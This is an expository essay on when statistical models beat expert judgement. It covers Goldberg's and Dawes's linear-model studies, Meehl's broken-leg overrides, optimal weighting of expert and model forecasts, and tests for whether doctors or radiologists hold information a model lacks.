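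Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient gave Goldberg further evidence that the models were removing noise. The averaged ratings correlated .35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical psychologist or model. A model of the averaged ratings did slightly worse, at .33. Averaging had already cancelled much of the individual variation, so the model had little noise left to remove and left out some valid knowledge.

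A 1976 study by Libby seemed to contradict Goldberg's result. Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the time and models built to imitate them 72%, and most officers beat their own models. But some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, which weighted-sum models handle badly. When Goldberg rescaled the ratios and rebuilt the models, 72% of the models beat their officers, so a model of a judge can lose to the judge because it was built carelessly.

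### Do the weights matter?

Goldberg's result suggested that experts have good policies but apply them unreliably. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes pointed out that this conclusion needed another comparison. If the models succeed because they capture an expert's knowledge of how much each cue should count, they should beat formulas whose weights were set without that knowledge.

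Dawes and Corrigan had made such formulas by putting all the cues on a common scale and choosing the size of each weight at random. They used prior knowledge to decide the direction in which each cue should count. They generated 10,000 of these formulas for each prediction task, and also tried one that gave every cue the same weight. The table lists the correlations with the true outcomes.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
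|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois graduate students' grades, judged by students at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, judged by students at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | — |

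The random formulas did about as well as the models of the judges, and often better, so the experts' weights contained little useful information beyond the direction of each cue. The random formulas also beat the judges themselves in four of the five tasks and tied with them in the other. A formula can evidently beat an expert without carefully chosen weights, as long as it counts each cue in the right direction and treats every case alike.

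The ellipses are a particularly hard test for a weighted sum. The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its features in pairs and adding the products, so the true rule wasn't a weighted sum of the features. People saw the right answer after every trial and became good at the task, but linear models of their judgements still did better than the people themselves.

The exact weights often matter little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to give similar results. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of .80, even though their weights are reversed. The correlation is usually higher when the cues are positively related, as test scores and grades tend to be. Equal weights do better than the average random formula because they are, in effect, the average of all the random weights, so the chance variation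 in each set cancels out.

Equal weights can even predict better than weights fitted to real outcomes. Dawes estimates that fitting helps only when there are at least 15 or 20 cases for every cue. Equal weights did better in the Illinois data, which had 90 students and ten cues, while fitted weights did clearly better in Goldberg's data, which had 861 patients and 11 cues. Equal weighting requires a common scale, because it makes no sense to add a grade average between 3 and 4 to a test score in the hundreds. This may be why simple sums of raw scores did less well in the meta-analysis of 136 studies.

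The faculty ratings come from Dawes's own department, where the admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated only .19 with professors' later ratings of the same people as students. This is weaker evidence against the committee than it looks, because the correlation comes from only 23 students, the committee having changed its rating scale, and chance could easily move a correlation from so few people by .3 or .4. The sample also leaves out rejected applicants, which lowers the correlation, as leaving out unreleased prisoners did in Pennsylvania.

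Dawes explains all these results by arguing that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining it. An applicant with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 may be better or worse than one with 680 and 3.7, and few professors know enough about the two scales to say which. Similarly, when pathologists rated cancer biopsies on nine features, their overall ratings of severity had almost no relation to how long the 193 patients lived. A formula that used their nine separate ratings did predict survival, so the pathologists had seen something useful on the slides but lost it when they combined what they saw into an overall rating.

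### How much is due to inconsistency?

Many researchers think experts lose mainly because they are inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), argue that inconsistency is the only plausible explanation of Goldberg's result. They cite Karelaia and Hogarth's 2008 meta-analysis of lens model studies, which found strong support for the same effect across many tasks. Grove and Meehl call the effect small but note that researchers had replicated it in 15 studies.

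In the four tasks in Dawes's table that involved real patients or students, replacing the judges with models of themselves raised the correlation by .03 to .17. Replacing those models with weights fitted to outcomes raised it by a further .07 to .15, which was the larger gain in three of the four tasks. For Goldberg's psychologists, most of the gap between their average correlation of .28 and the .46 achieved with fitted weights came from using the wrong weights. Averaging the judgments of all 29 psychologists raised the correlation only to .35, so many of them must have shared the same mistakes.

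These comparisons somewhat understate how much noise reduces judges' accuracy, because a model of a judge also leaves out any valid knowledge that doesn't fit a weighted sum. Inconsistency seems to be the most dependable cause of the experts' losses, though not always the largest. It affects people who know which cues matter and in which direction, and it is enough by itself for a formula with random weights to match them.

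### When experts develop real skill

Expert intuition can still be good. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied how fire commanders and other professionals make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree about experts but mostly agreed. Both accept that intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue brings back something the expert has learned. Skilled intuition therefore needs an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues, and enough practice and feedback to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise depends on such conditions.

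People can learn a regular pattern even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Poker involves a lot of chance, but good bets pay off often enough for players to learn to recognise them. A fire commander can learn the signs that a building is about to collapse, and soon finds out whether the warning was right. Share prices lack this kind of pattern, because if public information reliably predicted a price rise, the price would already have risen. Admissions officers struggle to learn for a different reason. They wait years to find out how a student turned out, and they don't see what happens to the applicants they reject.

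People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself, because he checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues and didn't wash his hands in between.

These conditions fit the professions that have done badly against formulas. In 1992, Shanteau reviewed evidence on many occupations and found real expertise among people such as livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants. The poor performers included clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, admissions officers, court judges and people who select staff, the same occupations that keep appearing in studies of clinical prediction. Doctors, nurses and auditors were in both groups because they were skilled at some parts of their work and not at others.

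Experts can't easily tell which parts those are. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could see how each would perform. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, but he still felt just as certain about each new candidate.

Feedback doesn't always help much, even when it is immediate. Grove and Meehl describe a study by Goldberg in which judges learned whether they were right after each of 861 questionnaire profiles. The judges still didn't come close to matching a simple formula with equal weights. When feedback does help, it mostly brings the weaker judges up to the level of the better ones.

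Even where both conditions hold, an expert may not beat a formula. Kahneman and Klein note that an experienced clinician can be better than a novice and still worse than a linear model. The regularity that lets a person learn also lets a researcher fit a rule, if someone has recorded the cues. In neonatal intensive care, the cues often hadn't been recorded. Experienced nurses could spot babies with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them closely about particular cases and found signs that weren't yet in the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults.

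## Can an expert who is less accurate than the model still improve its predictions?

An expert who sees signs that nobody has recorded, as those nurses did, can improve a formula's predictions even if the expert's own predictions are less accurate overall. Replacing the formula's prediction with the expert's usually makes it less accurate, unless the expert's evidence is very strong. But if the expert has some information the formula lacks, moving the formula's prediction towards the expert's by a small enough amount improves it on average.

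### The broken leg

Paul Meehl's 1957 paper *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* discusses replacing a formula's prediction outright with an expert's judgment. In its broken-leg case, the formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but nobody who knew that he had broken his leg would keep that figure.

Meehl thought that four features made it safe to overrule the formula in the broken-leg case. A broken leg is a plain fact that anyone can check. A huge number of past cases show that it almost always keeps people from getting about. Its effect doesn't depend on the person's other traits, such as temperament. And the prediction requires only common sense, not a disputed theory.

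Meehl contrasted this with a psychiatric patient called Jones, whose clinicians are tempted to overrule the formula because of their theory of what is going on in his mind. They are making an inference about Jones that others can't easily check. Nobody has counted how often such inferences come true, other facts about Jones could cancel or reverse the effect they expect, and the theory is in doubt. Meehl advised overruling the formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom".

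Meehl (1973) later argued in *Why I Do Not Attend Case Conferences* that an override may save one patient from the wrong classification, but that a policy of overriding will probably misclassify more patients than it saves. He had no doubt that an override is sometimes right. But clinicians can't easily tell when, and they think such cases are much more common than they are.

### When does an override pay?

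Suppose a formula gives a group of patients a 75% chance of staying in treatment, so it predicts that each of them will stay. A clinician notices a feature that some of these patients share and predicts that those patients will leave. Overriding the formula improves accuracy only if fewer than half of the patients with that feature stay. If 60% of them stay, the feature is informative, because these patients leave more often than the others. But the formula is still right about 60 out of every 100 of them, while the clinician is right about only 40.

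The observation would still be useful to anyone who wanted a probability. For these patients, lowering the forecast from 75% to 60% cuts the mean squared error from about 0.26 to 0.24, but lowering it to 25% raises the error to 0.36.

Experts also report broken legs that aren't there. Suppose the formula gives everyone a 90% chance of going to the cinema, and an expert reports 10 real broken legs and 100 imagined ones. Overruling the formula for the 10 people with real fractures gains 10 correct predictions, because none of them go. Of the other 100 people, 90 go and 10 stay at home, so overruling the formula for them gives 10 correct predictions instead of 90, a loss of 80.

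Even a careful expert can report many more false fractures than real ones. If one person in 1,000 has a broken leg, about 10 in a group of 10,000 will have one. An expert who spots all 10, but wrongly reports a fracture in 1% of the others, will also report about 100 false fractures.

How many false alarms an expert can raise without lowering overall accuracy depends on the probability the formula gave its prediction. At 90%, each real broken leg offsets only 1.25 imagined ones. At 75% it offsets two, and at 60% five. Mistaken overrides therefore do the least damage when that probability is close to 50%.

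Even the expert with 100 false alarms provides useful information. Of the 110 people who this expert says have broken legs, 90 go to the cinema, which is about 82% rather than 90%. So when this expert reports a broken leg, we should lower the forecast by about eight points.

People do seem prone to false alarms. Bishop and Trout's *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules* describes experiments in which people received a rule's predictions and could depart from them case by case. The participants, some of whom had been told that the rule alone was more reliable than experts, typically found more broken legs (cases that justify overriding the rule) than there were, and predicted less accurately than if they had followed the rule.

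Bishop and Trout make an exception for experts whose well-supported theory gives them a reason to depart from the rule, especially if that reason involves a cue the rule doesn't use. They give the example of medicine, where doctors understand why most of the factors in a rule for judging the extent of prostate cancer are predictive. They expect this advantage to be temporary, since somebody can build the expert's knowledge into a new rule. Rare facts are harder to build in, because no list could cover everything that might keep a person from the cinema.

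They also offer a general argument against overriding a rule. If the rule is more reliable than an expert and the two disagree, the rule is more likely to be right. For yes-or-no predictions, this has to be true across all the disagreements, because the rule and the expert are equally accurate wherever they agree. But it needn't be true of every kind of disagreement. An expert whose hunches about character are worthless may still be right about fractures. The argument also assumes that we must pick one prediction or the other, but with probabilities, or quantities such as sales, we can choose a number in between.

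### Moving part of the way

A small example shows what a number in between can do. Let the outcome be the sum of three unrelated parts:

Y = X + U + e

Here X stands for what the recorded inputs predict, U for the expert's private information, and e for what nobody could have foreseen. U and e each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

The model's prediction is X. It misses both U and e, so its mean squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. The expert uses X just as well and also sees U, but adds noise with a variance of 3, so the expert's prediction is X + U + noise. The expert's error comes from e and the noise, so the expert's mean squared error is 1 + 3 = 4.

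Judged by who is more accurate, the expert should go. But consider what happens if we start from the model's prediction and move some share of the way, w, towards the expert's:

| Share of the way to the expert (w) | Error from missing part of U | Error from noise | Error from e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (model alone) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ¼ | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 1 | 1.75 |
| ½ (equal average) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 |
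| ¾ | 0.0625 | 1.6875 | 1 | 2.75 |
| 1 (expert alone) | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Averaging the two predictions equally is no more accurate than using the model alone, because the expert's noise adds exactly as much error as the expert's information removes. Moving the model's prediction a quarter of the way toward the expert's makes it more accurate than either original prediction. Small moves help because errors are squared. Moving 1% of the way removes about 0.02 of the squared error that comes from missing U, and the noise adds only 0.0003.

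To find the best step, write the total error for any w:

(1 − w)² × Var(U) + w² × Var(noise) + Var(e)

This is smallest when its slope with respect to w is zero, which happens when (1 − w) × Var(U) = w × Var(noise). Solving for w gives:

w = Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(noise))

The gap between the expert's forecast and the model's consists of U plus noise. The best weight to give that gap is the share of its variation that comes from U. In the example, this is 1 / (1 + 3), or a quarter. So if a manager with this mixture of knowledge and noise forecasts sales 8,000 units above the model's figure, we should raise the model's figure by 2,000.

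The expert is more accurate than the model if Var(noise) is smaller than Var(U), but can improve the model's predictions as long as Var(U) is greater than zero. The improvement may be trivial, however. If the noise had a variance of 99, the optimal weight on the expert would be 1%, and the error would fall from 2 to 1.99.

Giving an expert too much weight is worse than giving too little. Any weight between zero and twice the best weight improves on the model, and any larger weight makes the predictions worse than the model's own. In the example the limit is one half, which is why the equal average was only as accurate as the model. Letting the expert override the model means giving the expert a weight of 1, which is twice the limit.

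Consulting more experts also helps if they all see U and their noise is independent. Averaging the predictions of three such experts cuts the variance of the noise from 3 to 1. The best weight on their average is then one half, and the error falls to 1.5.

### Experts who also misuse the recorded inputs

This expert used X perfectly, which real experts rarely do. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a harder example. X ranges from −2 to 2 and U from −1 to 1, but the expert notices only whether each is positive or negative. The expert's prediction is the sum of the two signs, each counted as +1 or −1, plus noise with a variance of 1. The model again predicts X.

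In a simulation by Alur and colleagues, the model's mean squared error was 1.33 and the expert's was 2.67. Some of the expert's error might have come from using the wrong scale, so they also rescaled the expert's predictions to fit the outcomes as closely as possible. This reduced the expert's error to 1.92, which was still higher than the model's.

Yet the expert's predictions, unlike the model's, reflect whether U is positive or negative. By the same arithmetic, moving the model's prediction about a fifth of the way toward the expert's lowers the error from 1.33 to about 1.23. The expert's crude use of X acts like added noise here, so the expert's prediction should get less weight, but not zero.

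Outside an invented example, nobody can observe U or the noise separately. But a record of past predictions is enough to estimate the weight. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) traces the usual method to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, who chose the weights that make the errors of the combined forecast vary as little as possible. Let M be the model's mean squared error, E the expert's, and C the average product of their errors on the same cases. If neither is systematically too high or too low, the expert's weight is:

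w = (M − C) / (M + E − 2C)

In the first example M is 2, E is 4 and C is 1, because e is the only error the model and the expert share. The weight is again a quarter. If the expert had seen only X and had added noise to the model's prediction, C would equal M and the weight would be zero. An expert can therefore get some weight by making different mistakes from the model's, even if they are larger.

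A positive weight may also come from the model's poor use of X, and ruling that out takes a separate statistical test. *The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts* describes a laboratory study in which people forecast 68 monthly series from a forecasting competition. Combined forecasts were more accurate than single ones, including when people's forecasts were combined with those of a simple statistical method. The participants probably had little inside knowledge of these series. Averaging the forecasts also worked far better than letting people combine them by judgement, so it matters that a fixed rule applies the weight.

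### Half model, half manager

The best-known advice on combining an expert's forecast with a model's is to give each equal weight. It comes from *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990), which compared managers' forecasts with those of simple statistical models in five business situations. The combined forecast beat both in all five. On average, it raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, by 0.09 over the better of the two alone. That is a 16% gain, from roughly 0.56 to 0.65. The models' scores came from cross-validation, which tests a model on data not used to fit it.

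Feddersen (2024) reports in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* that the managers and the models in the study were about equally accurate, and that the managers' forecasts accounted for an average of 25% of the variation that the models had missed.

The first detail explains why equal weights suited these companies. In the weight formula, the best weight is one half when Var(noise) equals Var(U), which is also when the expert and the model are equally accurate. If the simple set-up of X, U and e describes these firms fairly well, the 25% implies that the managers could see about half of what the models missed, and that noise then halved the benefit.

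Equal weights beat the model alone as long as the noise has less than three times the variance of U, and they beat the expert alone as long as the noise has more than a third of the variance of U. This wide range helps explain why *Combining Combined Forecasts* describes the equal average as both popular and robust. A company with only a few dozen past forecasts may do better with equal weights than with weights estimated from so little data. But if the noise in its managers' forecasts has more than three times the variance of U, giving them half the weight makes the combined forecasts less accurate than the model's alone.

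Goldberg's clinical psychologists had no information that the fitted formula lacked, and averaging their judgments with its predictions would have made the predictions less accurate. The formula alone correlated .46 with the diagnoses. Averaging it with a typical psychologist's judgments, after putting both on the same scale, would have lowered the correlation to about .42.

The managers' advantage therefore probably came more from what they knew than from any special talent for combining facts. *Judgmental Versus Statistical Prediction* proposes more generally that the relative accuracy of people and models depends on how much contextual information there is and whether both have it. Two business studies that Feddersen reviews fit this proposal. In 1988, Edmundson and colleagues found that practitioners who knew the particular products forecast significantly more accurately, but those who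 knew only the industry did not. In 1992, Sanders and Ritzman found that experienced warehouse planners did about as well as a statistical method on stable series and better on highly variable ones. Planners can add little to the forecast of a stable series because its history already predicts it well.

An expert's information can improve the forecast only if the model doesn't already include it. A manager may know that a promotion is coming and raise the sales forecast, without realising that the model's forecast already includes the promotion's effect. Feddersen calls this double counting. It only adds error, although to the manager it feels the same as using private information.

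Averaging has another weakness when the model and the expert each have information that the other lacks. Suppose the model has found a pattern, V, in thousands of records that the expert has never seen, so the outcome is now X + V + U + e. The model predicts X + V and the expert predicts X + U, without noise. If V, U and e each have a variance of 1, both forecasters have a mean squared error of 2. Averaging their predictions equally lowers the error to 1.5, but the average includes only half of V and half of U, when the best prediction would include all of both.

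No other split would fix this, because giving more weight to U takes weight away from V. As *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains, a weighted average gives shared information its proper weight and private information too little. Each forecast is a single number, so its weight applies to everything in it. Adding all of U to the model's prediction would reduce the error to 1, but we would have to ask the expert for U itself instead of a forecast.

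## How can one tell whether an expert knows something the model does not?

Asking experts for U directly assumes that they have some, and experts are poor judges of whether they do. Meehl proposed that clinicians log each disagreement with the formula, recording their own prediction and how confident they were in it. If they usually turned out to be right in the disagreements they felt surest about, the clinic could let them overrule the formula in such cases, and otherwise it would follow the formula.

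A log of this kind shows whether an expert's overrides improve predictions, which is a stricter test than whether the expert has private information. The expert who reported 100 imagined broken legs alongside 10 real ones would fail it, even though those reports were informative. An expert can also do well on this test without private information. If a formula gives age too little weight, a clinician who allows for age properly will win many disagreements using only what is in the file.

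Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. Alur and colleagues contrast their simulated expert, who notices only the signs of X and U, with another who notices only the sign of X and adds the same noise. The second expert has no private information, but the mean squared error of both works out to twice the model's. The first expert treats U as 1 or −1 when its size averages only a half, and this overreaction cancels the benefit of seeing its sign. Anyone who judged the two by accuracy would dismiss both, including the one who knows something the model does not. Beating the model doesn't prove that an expert has private information either, since the model may just be a bad one.

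### Swapping predictions between matched cases

These two experts do differ in one way. Among cases with the same X, one expert's predictions still tend to be higher when the outcome is higher, while the other's don't. Statisticians call the second pattern conditional independence, which here means that once we know X, the expert's prediction tells us nothing more about Y. The test that Alur and colleagues published in 2023 looks for departures from it:

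1. Pair up past cases whose recorded inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Add up the expert's errors over all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two predictions, so that each case gets the one the expert made for the other. Then add up the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, and count how often the shuffled predictions do better than the real ones, breaking ties at random.

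If the expert's predictions depend only on X and noise, any difference between the predictions for two cases with the same X is due to luck. The real predictions should then do about as well as predictions shuffled among such cases. If the shuffled predictions almost never do as well, luck is an unlikely explanation, and the expert was probably using something outside X to tell the cases apart.

Suppose a doctor has to decide which patients to admit to hospital. The doctor can make a mistake by admitting someone who would recover without help or by sending home someone who gets worse. In each of these invented pairs, the two patients have identical files.

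| Pair | One patient | The other patient | Effect of a swap on mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Admitted, got worse | Sent home, recovered | Adds two |
| B | Admitted, got worse | Sent home, recovered | Adds two |
| C | Admitted, got worse | Admitted, recovered | None |
| D | Admitted, recovered | Sent home, recovered | None |
| E | Admitted, recovered | Sent home, got worse | Removes two |

Only pairs A, B and E are informative, because in C the doctor made the same decision for both patients and in D both patients recovered. The doctor sorted two of these three pairs correctly. Three coin tosses would do at least as well half the time, so this result doesn't show that the doctor knows something the model does not. If the doctor sorted 20 of 30 informative pairs correctly, coin tosses would do at least as well only about 5% of the time.

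A swap never changes how many patients the doctor admits. The test therefore doesn't penalise a cautious doctor who admits nearly everyone, and its result doesn't depend on how much worse a missed emergency is than a wasted bed.

Alur and colleagues ran the test on 100 simulated sets of predictions by the expert who could see the sign of U, and the test detected the private information in 94 of them. When they matched the cases on U as well as X, which left the expert with no private information, the test wrongly detected some only 3% of the time.

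### Patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues then used the test on doctors' real decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients. The patients had come to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. The standard guide for this decision is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse, haemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted. Guidelines allow patients who score 0 or 1 to go home.

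The researchers treated admission as a prediction that the patient would receive urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of the patients had one of these outcomes.

The doctors were less accurate than a simple rule based on the score would have been. They admitted 86% of the patients, and about 55% of their decisions were right. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of the serious cases, compared with the doctors' 99%.

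But the doctors passed the test easily. Alur and colleagues formed 1,808 pairs, and a swap would have changed the number of mistakes in 70 of them, adding mistakes in 66 and removing them in four. None of 1,000 random shuffles did as well as the doctors' real decisions. The two patients' nine facts didn't match exactly in 265 of the pairs, but this doesn't explain the result. Among the 1,000 closest pairs, which all matched exactly, a swap would still have added mistakes in 42 and removed them in two.

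No formula that uses only those nine facts could tell the patients in an identical pair apart, so the doctors were doing more than making up for a crude score that a better formula could replace. The test is a much poorer measure of how much they knew. Only about 4% of the pairs were informative, partly because the doctors admitted nearly everyone.

### Other explanations for a positive result

The doctors' information may have been easy to record. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the score has no entry for them, and a doctor can ask the patient about them. If the doctors were using this information, a tenth item on the form would capture it. Rounding can also give doctors private information, because the score sorts haemoglobin into bands and the doctor may have seen the exact figure. When Alur and colleagues matched patients on exact figures instead, the doctors still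 came out ahead by 36 to 6 in the closest 1,000 pairs, although no two patients matched perfectly.

A decision can also change the outcome it is supposed to predict. If a doctor admits one of two identical patients on a whim, the admitted patient may receive urgent treatment that the other does not, and the doctor's choice would then look like foresight in the test. At these hospitals a specialist, rather than the emergency doctor, usually decided on that treatment, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. The researchers could also see which discharged patients came back to the same hospital system, so selective labels were less of a worry than usual.

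This difficulty is greater when the expert's job is to change the outcome. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to advisers at Georgia State University, who had a computer's risk rating for each student but also met the students in person. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 interventions they used, such as correcting a student's schedule or suggesting career counselling. Five of the interventions passed the test, meaning that students who received one of them had different later results from students with similar records who didn't.

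That could mean that the advisers knew whom to help, but an intervention that helps everybody would also pass the test, even if the advisers assigned it at random. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone can't establish that experts are targeting their help well. The advisers' notes do favour the explanation that they knew whom to help, because the notes often mention money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances that were missing from the computer's data.

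Advice raises a similar problem. According to *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026), if people make the best choice they can with the information they have, their results can't show whether they would have done better by following an adviser. Nobody sees the outcomes of the choices these people didn't make.

Poor matching can mislead even when the expert has no influence on the outcome. Suppose one patient in a pair is slightly older and therefore more likely to get worse. A doctor who uses age sensibly is more likely to admit that patient, so swapping the two decisions adds mistakes even though the doctor knows only what is in the file. Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases with three recorded inputs and an expert who had no private information. When they put every case into a pair, however badly matched, the test wrongly found private information every time.

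Using only the closest pairs avoids this but leaves less evidence. In another of their simulations, an expert had to sort about three-quarters of 25 informative pairs correctly for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the expert's extra knowledge. With 150 pairs, sorting about 60% correctly was enough. An expert who fails the test in a small sample may therefore still know something useful.

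### Grouping cases that the models cannot tell apart

Pairing is hopeless for chest X-rays, because no two are identical and even similar ones differ in thousands of details. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, relaxed the requirement. They group cases that look alike to every model in a chosen class, which might be eight particular programs or all decision trees up to a certain size. Within a group, no model f in the class has more than a negligible relation to the outcome:

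|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

Cov stands for covariance, which becomes correlation when rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and α is a small number. The models may distinguish the groups very well, but they do not help predict outcomes within each group. If the expert's judgement does predict outcomes within a group, it contains information the models lack.

The researchers can then improve the forecasts by fitting a line in each group that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgement. For outcomes and judgements between 0 and 1, they prove that this beats the mean squared error of every model in the class by at least:

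4 × Cov(expert's judgement, Y)² − 2α

A covariance of 0.1 would guarantee an improvement of 0.04, minus the small allowance for imperfect grouping. In a group where the covariance is zero, the line is flat, so the expert's judgement gets no weight.

They tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms from the leaderboard of a public competition. Over all 500 patients, three radiologists were about as accurate as the algorithms at detecting atelectasis, a partly or completely collapsed lung. But for 148 patients, or 29.6%, all eight algorithms gave the same answer, that the patient had the condition. The radiologists could still tell some of these patients apart:

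| | Patients with atelectasis correctly identified | Patients without it correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Every algorithm | 100% | 0% |
| Radiologist 1 | 84% | 43% |
| Radiologist 2 | 73% | 48% |
| Radiologist 3 | 93% | 19% |

The two percentages would add up to about 100 for someone who guessed at random, and the radiologists' totals were between 112 and 127. At least two of the radiologists also did better than the algorithms on a sizeable minority of patients for two of the other four conditions in the study. The study had too few data to tell for the remaining two.

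These radiologists had no private information, because they saw only the X-rays that the algorithms saw. They used those X-rays better than the eight algorithms tested did, but a better algorithm might match them. The comparison also used the algorithms' yes-or-no answers, and any finer score behind those answers might have ranked some of the 148 patients correctly. The correct diagnosis was itself the majority vote of five other radiologists, so the three may have scored higher partly because they shared their colleagues' habits.

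Another of their examples comes closer to testing for U. People guessed from photographs whether teams had solved an escape-room puzzle. The model received only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. It was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of participants. Yet people's guesses predicted success among photographs that no decision tree of up to five levels could usefully separate. The rest of each photograph was information that only people had, though a larger tree might have found some of the same signal in the 33 features.

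*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to the same bleeding patients. Matching 2,893 of the patients on all nine facts had produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. Grouping patients that small decision trees could not distinguish produced seven groups, and the doctors' decisions still helped to predict outcomes within them.

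But the gain in accuracy was small. When the researchers added the doctors' decisions to the forecasts for 724 other patients, the mean squared error fell from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that chance could explain. The doctors' judgement was most useful in one of the seven groups. If the hospitals had left only that group to the doctors and automated the other 86% of decisions, they would have admitted 54% of the patients who didn't need admission, instead of 77%. But they would have caught 97.4% of the serious cases, less than the 99% that guidelines expect.

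### Measuring how much each side knows

A manager who is deciding whether to keep paying for expert judgement needs to know how much it adds, and a significance test doesn't provide that. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, offer a measure. Let R stand for the best average payoff that anyone could achieve with some piece of information if they knew exactly how it related to the outcome. If M is the model's prediction and H is the human expert's, the value that the expert adds to the model is:

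R(M and H) − R(M)

In the earlier example with X, U and e, the expert's forecast was worth 0.25 to someone who already had the model's, because giving it the best weight lowered the error by that much. Replacing R(M) with R(H) gives the model's value to the expert. To estimate these values from past cases, researchers train one program to predict the outcome from M alone and another from M and H together, then compare the payoffs.

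To distinguish an expert's private information from a model's poor use of the recorded inputs, one has to compare the expert's judgement with all of those inputs instead of with the model's prediction. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) includes a measure of this kind, which captures the value of information that is in people's decisions but not in the available signals. All these figures are upper limits, because they show what someone could gain by using the information perfectly.

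Guo and colleagues applied their measure to chest X-rays, using the results of two blood tests as the outcome, which avoids grading radiologists against other radiologists' opinions. Each of five image models added information to the radiologists' written reports, and vice versa. Some of what the reports added may have come from the radiologists knowing why a doctor had ordered the X-ray, which the image alone doesn't show.

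Two equally accurate models can differ in how much they add to a person's judgement. In an experiment by Guo and colleagues, 421 people estimated house prices and then revised their estimates after seeing a model's. One model used two features that the researchers had disguised so people couldn't interpret them, while the other used only features that people understood. The researchers added noise to the first model's data to make the two about equally accurate. By their measure, the first was worth nearly twice as much to people who already had their own estimates. But it reduced people's errors only slightly more, by 6.2 percentage points compared with 6.0. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same distinction for successive generations of AI systems. A better benchmark score is evidence that a system's own predictions are worth more, but its usefulness as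 an assistant depends on the joint value of its information and the person's.

Guo and colleagues also analysed the judgements of 5,524 people on whether videos were genuine or AI-made fakes. A detection model's predictions held about 65% of the value of all the available information, while people's unaided judgements held about 15%. Among other things, people missed whether a face in the video flickered, a cue that would have improved their judgements more than the model's predictions. After people saw the model's predictions, their judgements still held only about 30%.

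## Do experts who may overrule a model make its decisions better?

Courts, hospitals and companies that use a predictive model usually let someone overrule it, hoping that this person will notice unusual facts that matter to a case but that the model doesn't consider. In most of the settings where researchers have been able to check, overrides made decisions worse on average. But some judges did better than the model they overruled, and some kinds of business adjustment also helped. Checking is hard because the decision often determines whether anyone sees the outcome.

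### Selective labels

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. The court later learns whether a released defendant came back for the hearing and whether the police arrested them again, but nobody can find out what a detained defendant would have done if released. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues described this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Earlier human decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, so those cases aren't a random sample.

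If we use the outcomes of similar defendants who were released to fill in the missing outcomes of those who were detained, we assume that the judge had no private information, which is what we want to find out. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with the same risk score, releases 80 and detains 20. Eight of the 80 offend, which is 10%. If 10% of the other 20 would also have offended, releasing everyone would have led to ten offences. But the judge may have detained those 20 because the police reports described threats against witnesses. If half of them would have offended, releasing everyone would have led to 18.

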